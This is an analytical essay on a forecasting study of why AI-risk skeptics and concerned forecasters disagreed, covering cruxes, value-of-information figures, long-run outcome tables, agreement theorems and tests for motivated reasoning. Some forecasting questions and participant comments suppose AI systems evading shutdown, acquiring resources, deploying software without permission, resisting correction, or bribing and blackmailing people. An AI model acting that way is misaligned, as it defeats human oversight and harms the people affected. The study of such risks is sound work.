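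Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, gave the finding a 55% chance, while Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, gave it 1%. Riley would rise to 35% if the answer were yes and fall to about 24% if it were no, and Flint would hardly move. As with Blake and Yael, the expected drop in their disagreement depends on whose probability of a yes one uses. It is 23% at the compromise probability of about 10%, but only about 2% at Riley's 55%.

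A yes would greatly raise a few skeptics' estimates of catastrophe. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim from 0.02% to 5%, because "an AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing". Kim gave a yes only a one in a thousand chance, but that case accounts for about a quarter of Kim's total estimate. Xander, a concerned participant, would go from 35% to 45%. The gap between Kim and Xander would widen from 35 percentage points to 40, but in log-odds it would shrink by about two-thirds.

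The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Eight would become more worried and three less. Xander thought it would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Ume's risk estimate would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system with all these abilities would have to be clever enough to acquire resources and evade shutdown, but too weak to cause a catastrophe and foolish enough to reveal itself. If testers reported the abilities and humanity had survived, the system was probably aligned and had cooperated. Zoe would be a little less worried because a yes would show that evaluators were doing their job well. Riley expected both a better policy response and less time to prepare, and didn't know which would matter more.

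People who would worry less after a yes must worry more after a no, because their current estimate has to equal the weighted average of their estimates after each answer. Ume gave a yes a 6% chance, so a no would raise Ume's estimate to about 64%. Another participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 17% after a yes, so it would rise to about 30% after a no. Both camps expect a no, which would bring most of the concerned participants closer to the skeptics but move these people further away.

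The wording also left room for very different events. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell what "avoid being deactivated" required. An AI might only need to rent servers from several cloud companies, so that other copies could replace any that were shut down. Or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters, which the reader considered much harder. Some skeptics worried that the bar was too low. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that a model had technically passed. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance, but said the chance would be "far, far lower" for a model doing these things unprompted in the wild. A yes would barely change his estimate of catastrophe, probably because most of the yes answers he imagined were technicalities.

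Another fairly strong convergent crux was whether the computing power needed for a leading result in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Participants saw such a drop as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The concerned camp gave it a 15% chance and the skeptics 2%. As with the METR question, the concerned participants would be slightly less worried if it didn't happen.

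### Whose change of mind would count

The most divergent crux resolving by 2030 was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say their estimates of existential catastrophe had halved. This was the concerned camp's most informative question for 2030, worth 2.43% of the maximum value of information (VOI) to its median member, but it was worth nothing to the median skeptic. Of the nine skeptics who answered it, six or seven wouldn't have changed their forecasts (Rosenberg and colleagues give both figures). Gus said that these researchers seemed to think very differently and hadn't been convincing so far, so their changing their minds might not be a reason to follow them, depending on why they had done so.

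Riley thought the researchers had a 20% chance of becoming that much less worried. If they did, Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15%, and if they didn't, it would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a skeptic whose estimate was practically zero, gave the change a 1% chance and wouldn't update either way. Using a compromise between their probabilities for the change, the expected gap between their estimates grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

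Both camps expected a no to each question, but for most of the concerned participants a no from METR would lower their estimate of the risk, while a no from the researchers would raise it. If neither event has happened by 2030, the two effects should partly cancel. Nobody knows by how much, because the organisers asked for forecasts conditional on only one event at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the correlations between cruxes among its open problems.

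The skeptics' best crux was also about their own peers: whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would, in 2030, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 5% or more, up from 0.38%. If that happened, the median skeptic would put the chance at 1%. The question's value of information (VOI) to the median skeptic was 1.15% of the maximum. Its absolute VOI was about 20 times that of the runner-up, which also relied on a superforecaster panel. The skeptics' best crux ranked above each of the other questions in about 75% of the resampled groups.

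Neither camp expected to learn much from the other's experts. The superforecasters' question was worth 0.43% of the maximum to the median concerned participant, while the skeptics expected to learn nothing from the alignment researchers.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, new evidence must have persuaded them, rather than meaning that they would simply copy their peers. This is sensible, though it may also reflect group loyalty, but it makes the question an unhelpful crux. If the answer were yes, we would know that something had persuaded the superforecasters, but not what it was. The two camps could even be waiting for the same evidence and disagree only about whom they trust to recognise it.

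### Questions that moved almost nobody

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median person in both camps. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw little connection between such growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that growth had been about that fast in the late 1990s. Two others were whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them, and whether supporters of one American party would be at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority.

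The camps' disagreement over the near future may have little to do with their disagreement over catastrophe. The concerned camp gave mandatory testing an 80% chance and the skeptics gave it 10%, one of the largest differences on any question. Learning that testing would become mandatory couldn't have changed the concerned participants' views much, since they already expected it. Learning that it wouldn't should have surprised them, but the median participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe wouldn't have changed then either.

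Two of the other zero-value questions were about *instrumental convergence*, the supposed tendency of AI systems to seek power whatever their goals. Both camps thought this idea mattered, so the questions were probably badly worded. One required four peer-reviewed examples of the behaviour, which Ume thought would be easy to produce. Wesley said the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". The other was about a hypothetical poll of scientists in other fields. The sixth question, about AI systems writing review articles and popular apps without help, didn't move the median person either.

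A VOI of zero can also be a sign of haste, because repeating one's existing estimate is the quickest answer and always produces a zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, Eve gave a 15% chance to a question about AI-driven cyberattacks and estimated a 3% chance of catastrophe, both overall and assuming the attacks happened. All six zero-value questions were flash questions.

### What explosive growth would mean

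The question of whether economic growth will exceed 15% in any year by 2070 had 8.93% of the maximum possible value of information for the median concerned participant, far more than any question resolving by 2030. The two camps' forecasts didn't overlap, ranging from 0.1% to 11.2% among skeptics and from 15% to 75% among concerned participants.

Such growth would make ten of the 22 participants more worried and eight less worried, and would make no difference to the other four. Vincent, a concerned participant, would go to 60% after a yes and about 14% after a no, reasoning that AI useful enough to transform the economy has a lot in common with AI powerful enough to end the world. Xander would drop to about 25% after a yes, because humanity would have survived a year alongside extremely capable AI. Stella would also be less worried, because a yes would mean people had kept control. Among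 the skeptics, Ash would go up from 0.1% to 0.5%, and Dean would go down from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no link, because he thought extinction would come from serious misalignment rather than growth.

The researchers classed this as one of the strongest divergent cruxes, but the result was fragile. Six of the eleven concerned participants would be less worried if the answer turned out to be yes, and therefore more worried if it turned out to be no, which is the answer the skeptics expect. The other five would move towards the skeptics if the answer were no. If one of the six had taken the opposite view, the median pair would probably have converged.

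Economists and AI researchers often argue about how likely explosive growth is. These answers suggest that agreeing on the probability wouldn't resolve the dispute about catastrophe, because people could still draw opposite conclusions from explosive growth if it happened.

### Red flags and green flags

The skeptics' *red flags*, the events that would alarm them most, included the pair of escalating AI-caused disasters by 2030, the METR finding, and an AI influencing an election on its own initiative. The median skeptic gave the disasters a 0.25% chance, but would raise their risk estimate to 1.3%, 13 times the starting figure, if they happened. After any of the three events, the median skeptic's estimate would be roughly 1%, or 1.5% by one of the researchers' figures for the election, still far below the concerned camp's 20% to 25%.

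A red flag can also be a good crux if it is likely enough. The concerned camp's main example was a declared war between two major powers, which would raise the median estimate to 40%. The camp gave this an 11.5% chance, and it had the second-highest value of information among their questions for 2030.

The researchers also looked for *green flags*, events that would make people much less worried. The concerned camp's estimate would fall to 2% if experts chosen by the concerned participants agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment. It would fall to 8% if developers built a capable language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and had robust theoretical reasons to believe it would never fail. Several participants explained that the theoretical reasons were the important part, because providing them would mean that researchers understood such models far better than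 they did in 2023.

The skeptics' median forecast was already so low that good news could not reduce it by much. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, their median would drop to 0.05%. An enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months would lower it to 0.09%, and would lower the concerned camp's median to 9%. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so they valued a slowdown mainly because it would delay the danger until after 2100.

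### Differences within the camps

Most participants' best crux differed from their camp's. For the median skeptic, the most informative question scored 9.53% of the maximum, compared with 1.15% for the camp's top question. For the median concerned participant, the figures were 5.29% and 2.43%. Part of this difference is an artefact, because picking each person's highest score from dozens of rough answers also selects for exaggerated ones. But the best cruxes for pairs varied too. Although the METR question was the most common, 23 different questions were the best convergent crux for at least one pair.

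The concerned participants agreed more often about which way an event should move them. For example, all those who answered would be less worried if three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, and more worried if an AI wrote and deployed better AI-writing software without permission. But they sometimes differed greatly on how much an event should move them. One put the chance of existential catastrophe at 90% if the pair of escalating disasters happened, and another put it at 6%.

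The skeptics more often said that an event would make no difference, sometimes even when they thought it likely. Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI-controlled robot would be able to assemble a complicated model Ferrari from written instructions. The median skeptic gave it 5%, and Yael, from the concerned camp, gave it 33%. Yael would be more worried if it happened, but Flint's estimate of the risk would stay at 1.1%.

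## Why the estimates did not converge

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons the camps still disagreed after eight weeks of discussion. The camps might have engaged too little with each other's arguments. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030, or over the longer run. Or they might have disagreed about how the world works in general, not just about AI.

Too little engagement is the easiest explanation to set aside, since each camp could reproduce most of the other's arguments. This evidence is only moderate, because deeper understanding might take more than eight weeks. But there is also a mathematical reason not to expect discussion to move the skeptics far.

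### The 10% limit

One skeptic raised their forecast tenfold after realizing that an estimate today should equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, credits this principle to the economist Robin Hanson. The principle also limits how far someone with a very low estimate can expect it to rise.

Suppose a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance that something would one day raise it to 1%. Those cases alone would contribute 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% to the average of their possible future estimates, which is twice their current estimate. The highest chance they can allow is 0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%, and only if their estimate falls to zero in every other case.

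The limit is much tighter for agreement with the other camp. At the final medians, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.12% can't coherently give more than a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%. A concerned participant at 20% can give up to an 80% chance of one day falling to 0.12%, because they think there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe will happen. If the camps ever agree, both should expect that to happen mostly because the concerned participants lowered their estimates.

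The skeptics' small movements are therefore poor evidence of stubbornness. They are also poor evidence that the skeptics are right, since the limit applies to what people expect and not to what happens. If the skeptics are badly wrong, events could raise most of their estimates above 1%. One skeptic's estimate rose from 0.4% to 1.1% during the exercise, after the participant became worried about a period in which AI systems gain more and more control without yet being clearly superior, and about an AI that has no connection with humans.

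### Expectations for 2030

The camps still disagreed when both assumed the same near-term events, which suggests that they did not differ mainly over the next few years. In the in-depth forecasts, for example, a finding that AI had dangerous autonomous abilities would raise the median skeptic's estimate only from 0.1% to 0.25%, and the median concerned participant's from 22.9% to 30.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one near-term question could explain about 5% to 10% of the disagreement.

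This is strong evidence that no single one of their questions explains the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that short-term expectations in general don't explain it, because nobody gave forecasts that assumed several surprising events at once. The researchers may also have missed the best questions, though they doubt that any one question could resolve much of the disagreement. If two people expected the answer to a question to remove most of their disagreement, they would already disagree less.

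The structure of the argument about AI suggests another reason. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe the case for worrying about rogue AI in five steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. An AI with almost any goal will find it useful to keep running and to acquire resources.
3. AI systems that improve themselves may become far more capable than people.
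4. Such systems would resist attempts to correct them.
5. People would then be unable to regain control.

In an invented example, a skeptic gives each of an argument's five steps a 25% chance of being right, assuming the earlier steps are, and a concerned person gives each step 72.5%. Multiplying the five chances gives about 0.1% for the skeptic and 20% for the concerned person, so a threefold difference at each step becomes a 200-fold difference in the result. If new evidence convinced both that one step was certainly right, their estimates would rise to 0.4% and 28% and still differ by a factor of 70.

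### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed both camps about longer-term outcomes. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, as judged by a panel of American economists. The median estimate of the chance that it would exist by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. The researchers measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives out of ten. For 2020 to 2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

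| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI halves the population, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through deliberate misuse | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4, without anyone intending it | 1% | 2.5% |
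| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The concerned camp gave nearly three times as much probability as the skeptics to an excellent future, one in which the typical country is happier than almost any country today. The skeptics expected AI to cause less change, good or bad, so they were less worried about extinction but no more hopeful.

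The first six rows of the table describe severe harms. The researchers also asked when at least one of them would happen.

| At least one severe harm | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the thousand years, the concerned camp put the chance of severe harm at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. The concerned camp expected nearly all of the danger before 2100 and thought humanity would be fairly safe if it got that far. The skeptics thought the next century would be about as dangerous as this one. Pascal, a concerned participant, had guessed this during the discussions.

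Rosenberg and colleagues call this "substantial evidence" that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods and a broader set of harms. The totals are close, but the two camps may be worried about different things. Before 2100, low well-being accounts for about 6.5 percentage points of the skeptics' 7.6, and extinction for less than a tenth of a point. Extinction is the largest part of the concerned camp's figure. Nobody asked which harms the skeptics expected after 2100. They may also have expected a higher chance of extinction by then, since Blake mentioned putting the chance of extinction by 2200 at 4% on another forecasting site, though not necessarily because of AI.

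The camps also disagreed about when AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Under the question's terms, AI would by then be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think this displacement would necessarily be bad.

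The skeptics expected powerful AI within the century but thought it would take more than 300 years longer to dominate the world. The researchers interviewed three of them to find out why. These three expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and physical skills to lag behind mental ones. They also thought AI might run out of useful training data, or that people might decide not to use it widely. Two said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. The concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots because it could act through computers or by bribing or blackmailing people.

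Both camps expected powerful AI by 2100 but gave very different chances that it would deliberately cause extinction, so timing can't explain all of the disagreement. Kim, a skeptic, argued that a very powerful AI would have little need to exterminate people, while a weaker one might need to but would probably fail. Xander, who was in the concerned camp, thought Earth's resources would matter most to an AI early in its expansion, before it could get them elsewhere. Stella, from the same camp, argued that someone would eventually give a highly intelligent system a goal without limits, and that safer systems might be too restricted to stop it.

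The participants also disagreed about how society would respond. James, a skeptic, compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to early harm. James also said their own estimate was low partly because AI safety researchers' estimates were high, since worried people take precautions. Riley, one of the concerned participants, pointed to how badly governments had handled nuclear weapons and climate change.

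The wide gap between the forecasts is strong evidence that long-term expectations differ. But that difference leaves much unexplained, because people who had read the same arguments and largely agreed about the technology of 2100 still expected very different consequences.

### What each camp treats as normal

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the estimates did not converge partly because the two groups held different general beliefs about the world. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that complicated theories rarely hold up in practice. Many concerned participants thought AI would change so much that past rates were a poor guide, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

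Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within 77 years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves.

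They also chose different *base rates*, or how often similar things have happened before. Someone who considered only that humanity has lasted about 300,000 years would put the chance of extinction in any given century at very roughly one in 3,000, or 0.03%. Someone who considered what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived would start with a far higher estimate. The concerned participant who found new evidence about earlier human species revised their base rate and lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%, but did not adopt the skeptics' base rate.

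Skeptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for extinction, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for survival. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Both calculations can be arithmetically correct, but each assumes that the default outcome follows if any item on its list does not happen, so the result depends heavily on the choice of default.

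In a call with Blake, Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car whose engine keeps getting more powerful and whose brakes don't work. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed, and Wesley couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but he was fairly sure it would happen unless someone fixed the engine. Blake agreed that the car might crash, but said the question was whether it would crash "between mile marker 1 and 1.1". He thought it suspicious that the danger should fall within the lifetimes of people alive today. Wesley then asked whether Blake would still start from humanity's long record if a far more intelligent alien species had landed. Both thought afterwards that they had found something important, but neither could turn it into a forecasting question.

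Differences in worldview could plausibly explain much of the gap, but the evidence is weak. Rosenberg and colleagues drew their conclusions from participants' comments and did not measure general beliefs. The camps also differed in profession.

### Dangers they disagreed about less

In the 2022 tournament, experts were more worried than superforecasters about biological and nuclear risks as well as AI, but Rosenberg and colleagues say the gap was much more pronounced for AI. That is true in percentage points. For extinction by 2100, the gap was about 2.6 points for AI and just under 0.5 for nuclear war. The ratios were almost the same, however, with the experts' median about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The two groups agreed about asteroids, where there is a long record. Measured by ratio, then, the tournament suggests that the groups differ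 generally over dangers without such a record, and that only a little of the difference is specific to AI.

The 2023 survey suggests that the disagreement is also partly about AI itself. The concerned camp's median probability for AI intentionally causing extinction was about 800 times the skeptics'. For people using AI to cause extinction, for instance by developing extremely dangerous weapons, it was about 18 times as high. This second category includes AI-assisted biological attacks. Blake, who thought extinction very unlikely, named a lethal virus designed with AI as one way most of humanity might die by 2100. He expected AI to put immense power in the hands of individuals and small groups, and to raise the risk of catastrophe as nuclear weapons had.

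People have already built biological weapons and tried to kill with them, so a forecaster can believe in this danger without accepting any theory about what an AI would want. This fits the skeptics' preference for evidence over theory, and suggests that they find the claims about AI's goals the hardest part of the argument to accept.

### Causes, forecasts and values

The camps might also have disagreed about what matters, but the 2023 exercise could easily have missed such a difference because its questions were mostly about probabilities. *Why They Disagree* provides evidence from a different group of people, speaking on podcasts. Its September 2026 version covers episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026, and uses an ensemble of language models to break each speaker's argument into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

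On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared the arguments for each optimistic conclusion with those for each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and judged that the arguments contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. For each contradiction, they looked for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

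Claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots but only 28.6% of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but 10.7% of the premises. Values and current facts were less common among the roots (11.1% and 19.0%) than among the premises (16.6% and 38.6%).

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures keeping up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

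This is fairly good evidence that the public dispute over extinction is mostly about causes and predictions. The same method can detect disagreement over values, since it found more of it, about a third of the total, in arguments about AI companions. But speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, and the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked how well the models had reconstructed each argument, not whether the models had correctly identified where two arguments disagree.

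### Aumann's theorem

If the camps mostly agree about values, why doesn't sharing evidence bring their probabilities together? In theory it should. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they have the same *prior* and their current probabilities for the event are *common knowledge*. A prior is the set of probabilities a person would give before seeing any evidence. The current probabilities are common knowledge if each person knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

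The two people don't have to share their evidence, because each person's probability is a clue to it. Suppose they both start at 50%. One sees evidence that raises their probability to 75%, and the other sees independent, equally strong evidence that lowers theirs to 25%. If they exchange probabilities and each knows what kind of evidence the other could have seen, both can work out that the evidence cancels out and return to 50%.

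Eight weeks should be plenty of time for two people with a common prior to come close to agreement. Aaronson suspected that real conversations might be too short for this, but he proved that two such people can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For a distance of five percentage points, that is a few hundred bits, up to a constant factor.

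Aaronson also shows that if one such person announces a probability of 90%, that person should expect the other's next estimate to be 90% on average, even if it was 5% a moment ago. A concerned participant who told a skeptic "25%" should therefore have expected the skeptic's next estimate to be 25% on average. The skeptic, at 0.1%, should likewise have expected the concerned participant to come down to 0.1% on average. Nothing in the discussions suggests that anyone expected this.

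The participants roughly met only one of the theorem's conditions, by sharing their forecasts on an online platform and discussing them on calls.

Aumann's agreement theorem assumes that people update perfectly and know that others do too. The participants sometimes gave logically impossible answers and, more importantly, doubted the other camp's reasoning. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that even people with the same prior can keep disagreeing if one weakens assumptions such as common knowledge that everyone updates only on true propositions. Blake thought the concerned camp spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Someone who believes this won't treat that camp's estimate as a reliable sign that it has good evidence.

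The common prior is the assumption that fails most clearly. Wesley and Blake started from opposite defaults, and Rosenberg and colleagues think that discussion and online reading gave the camps little new evidence to overcome such a difference. The economics paper *Public Disagreement* models a population in which people have different priors as well as different information, and can disagree openly.

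Some methods of reaching agreement require less of people, but they are hard to apply here. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives guarantees that hold over a long series of interactions, not for a single conversation about a single case. Those guarantees might help two doctors who see many patients together, but human extinction is a single case.

Different priors explain how the camps could keep disagreeing, but they don't show that either camp was justified. Aaronson asks what made the priors differ. If the cause was a person's friends, career or genes, that person would have held the opposite view had these been different, and it is unclear why they should trust the view they happen to have. Tyler Cowen and Hanson argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that typical disagreements come partly from random influences on belief and partly from each person's prior belief that they reason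 better than others. People tend to disapprove of such priors in others.

In 2023, each camp expected to learn more if its own experts changed their minds than if the other camp's experts did. This may be the same self-favoring at the group level, or one camp may have better judges.

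## What updating patterns can show about motivated reasoning

People who disagree honestly would also trust their own experts and be reluctant to move, much as motivated reasoners would, so these habits are weak evidence that the opposing camp believes what suits it. Hahn and Harris (2014) stress in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that measuring a bias requires a model of how an ideal reasoner would treat the same evidence. For probabilities, the usual model is Bayes' rule.

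Several tests can help show whether a forecaster's updates reflect motivated reasoning. Nobody should be able to predict which way an unbiased forecaster will revise an estimate next. Welcome news shouldn't affect them more than equally strong unwelcome news, and their conditional forecasts should be consistent with one another. They should trust a source according to its reliability, whichever side it is on, and their estimates shouldn't depend on what they stand to gain.

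### Six falls and no rises

A rational forecaster expects their future revisions to average out to zero, so steady drift in one direction looks suspicious. One skeptic who kept thinking about the question after the exercise formally ended reported "steadily revising my risk estimates downwards". That isn't a fault in itself, because the evidence may have happened to point the same way several times. But anyone who expects such revisions to continue should make them all at once.

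The most suspicious pattern in the 2023 forecasts is in the concerned camp, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Suppose each of the six was equally likely to go up or down, and each moved independently, like six tosses of a coin. The chance of all six going the same way would be

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3%.

Rational updating requires expected rises and falls to balance on average, but they don't have to be equally likely. Someone whose estimate is 25% might reasonably expect a 75% chance of dropping to 22% after a quiet few months and a 25% chance of jumping to 34% after an alarming event, since 0.75 × 22% + 0.25 × 34% = 25%. If six such people updated independently, all six would drop about 18% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold below which many researchers treat a result as evidence against chance.

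A fairer test uses the average change, which was a fall of five percentage points across the eleven participants. If their changes were independent, a standard t-test against zero change gives a p-value of about 0.09. One person's fall from 60% to 30% accounts for more than half of the group's net fall.

The changes weren't independent, because everyone was reading the same news about AI, and three of the six gave the public or political response to it as their reason. Suppose the news in a given spring is equally likely to be reassuring or alarming, and each person who moves has an 80% chance of moving in the direction of the news. The chance that all six move the same way is then 0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶, or 26%. If each follows the news 90% of the time, it is 53%. Even without the three who cited the response, the agreement would be weak evidence, because three people moving independently and at random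 would all move the same way a quarter of the time.

The direction of the changes also fits badly with critics' usual accusation that members of the concerned camp have an interest in keeping the danger looking large. That interest would make them slow to lower their estimates, but they were the ones who lowered them. Saying that they wanted to believe humanity would be safe does not explain the change, because a theory of motive this flexible could account for a change in either direction.

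Some philosophers also doubt that predictable drift in opinion is always irrational. Kevin Dorst has argued that a rational person can sometimes foresee which way their opinion will move when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Arguments about AI catastrophe are very ambiguous in this sense.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that uses the size of changes in people's beliefs as well as their direction. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty at probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

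Somebody who goes from 50% to 80% and back, twice, has a movement of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36 but ends up exactly as uncertain as when they started, which suggests that they are overreacting to noise. Somebody who drifts from 40% to 0% in four equal steps has a movement of only 0.04, while their uncertainty falls by 0.24, so they have become certain on very little evidence. A Bayesian could show either pattern by chance, but Bayesians would not show it regularly across many people and questions.

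Between the eleven concerned participants' first and last forecasts, movement totals 0.107 and the fall in uncertainty totals 0.103. This almost perfect pass is mostly luck. With only two forecasts, *p* and then *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). A falling forecast therefore counts as too much movement if it started above 50% and too little if it started below. The two participants who started at 65% and 60% contributed an excess of 0.09, which nearly cancelled the shortfall of 0.086 from the other four who moved.

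The test needs a long series of forecasts from each person. Rosenberg and colleagues list everyone's first and last estimates, which hides some of the movement. One skeptic went from 0.1% to 0.3% and then back to 0.2%. Measured as the sum of squared changes, this person's movement was five times what the first and last forecasts imply. Even with a full series, a failed test would show that people were updating badly, but not that a motive was the cause.

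### Welcome and unwelcome news

Testing whether people respond unequally to good and bad news requires news of the same strength in both directions, and real news doesn't come in matched pairs. Conditional forecasts describe how a person would respond to either answer, but they can't replace this test. The forecasts for a "no" are imputed in a way that makes the expected change exactly zero, so the calculated figures can't show whether a participant would dismiss unwelcome news in practice.

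The skeptics' answers about hypothetical events are mild evidence against the accusation of motivated reasoning. Nine of the ten who answered said they would be more worried if an AI swayed an election on its own initiative, and nine of ten said the same about an AI that wrote and deployed better AI-writing software without asking. Only seven of ten said they would be less worried if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment. If the skeptics were protecting a low estimate, one would expect them to say that alarming events would make no difference to it. The evidence is only mild because it is easy to say one would change one's mind, and because an estimate near zero has little room to fall.

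The size of the changes looks worse for the skeptics. Even the two escalating disasters would raise their median estimate only to 1.3%. But people often underreact to strong evidence even when they have no stake in it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

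This habit could easily look like wishful thinking about AI. Each month without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, while a disaster would be strong evidence of danger. A person who overreacts to the quiet months and underreacts to a disaster would seem to prefer good news, even if they had no preference.

### Contradictory answers

Motives can also make a participant's forecasts contradict each other. Someone who wants to seem open-minded might say that some event would change their mind dramatically, while keeping an overall estimate too low to be consistent with that. This was apparently rare, since very few of the 2023 forecasts were logically impossible. Those few could equally have been arithmetic errors, and the researchers' requests for corrections may have removed some evidence of motive along with the errors.

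Passing the check doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because a person can hold consistent beliefs that all lean the way they would like. People as careful as superforecasters might even be better than most at defending a conclusion they already want. *Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, tested a version of this idea. It reports little evidence that more analytic people strayed further from the Bayesian benchmark in the direction of their politics, and their beliefs were generally closer to it. If this carries over to AI, the participants' skill counts slightly in favor of both camps.

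### Trust in allies

Each camp expected to learn most if its own experts changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects *informational influence* (trust in what those experts would have learned) more than *normative influence* (going along with one's peers), but they leave separating the two to future work.

The researchers couldn't separate the influence of evidence from that of social pressure because the forecasts would look the same under both. A skeptic who would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the superforecasters became worried might be following the evidence or following the crowd. A better question would change only one of these influences. Researchers could tell half the participants that their peers would see their new estimates, and the other half that nobody would. If people changed their estimates more when they expected peers to see them,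 that would be a sign of social pressure. Researchers could also describe a group of forecasters by its track record, without saying which camp it belonged to, and see whether participants still gave its opinion the same weight.

Even purely informational trust may be motivated. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* proposes a model in which people want all their beliefs to be accurate but also want particular answers to a few core questions. To keep their overall view plausible, they distort beliefs they don't otherwise care about, such as whether a source is credible. A person who badly wants AI to be safe could come to think that alignment researchers are naive, and then respond reasonably, given that opinion, to everything those researchers say.

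### Biased and unbiased people can look alike

The main objection to all these tests is that people with different priors should respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose a stranger publishes a report saying that AI is dangerous. Two people each think there is a 50% chance that the stranger is an expert who is always right, and a 50% chance that the stranger is guessing and equally likely to call AI dangerous or safe. One person initially puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 50%, the other at 1%, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

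| | Starts at 50% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in danger after an alarming report | 75% | 2.9% |
| Trust in the stranger after an alarming report | 50% | 2% |
| Trust in the stranger after a reassuring report | 50% | 66% |

The person who started at 1% now has almost no trust in the alarming report's author, and would have trusted a reassuring report's author more than before. An onlooker would probably call this motivated reasoning, even though the person has no motive and both people have tripled their odds of danger.

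Little and Nunnari (2025) discuss this problem in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Researchers call it *observational equivalence* and have recognized it since at least 1993. To judge a change in someone's belief, one must know what they believed before and after, how likely the evidence really was if the claim were true, and how likely it was if the claim were false. Nobody knows either of those likelihoods for something like an essay on AI risk.

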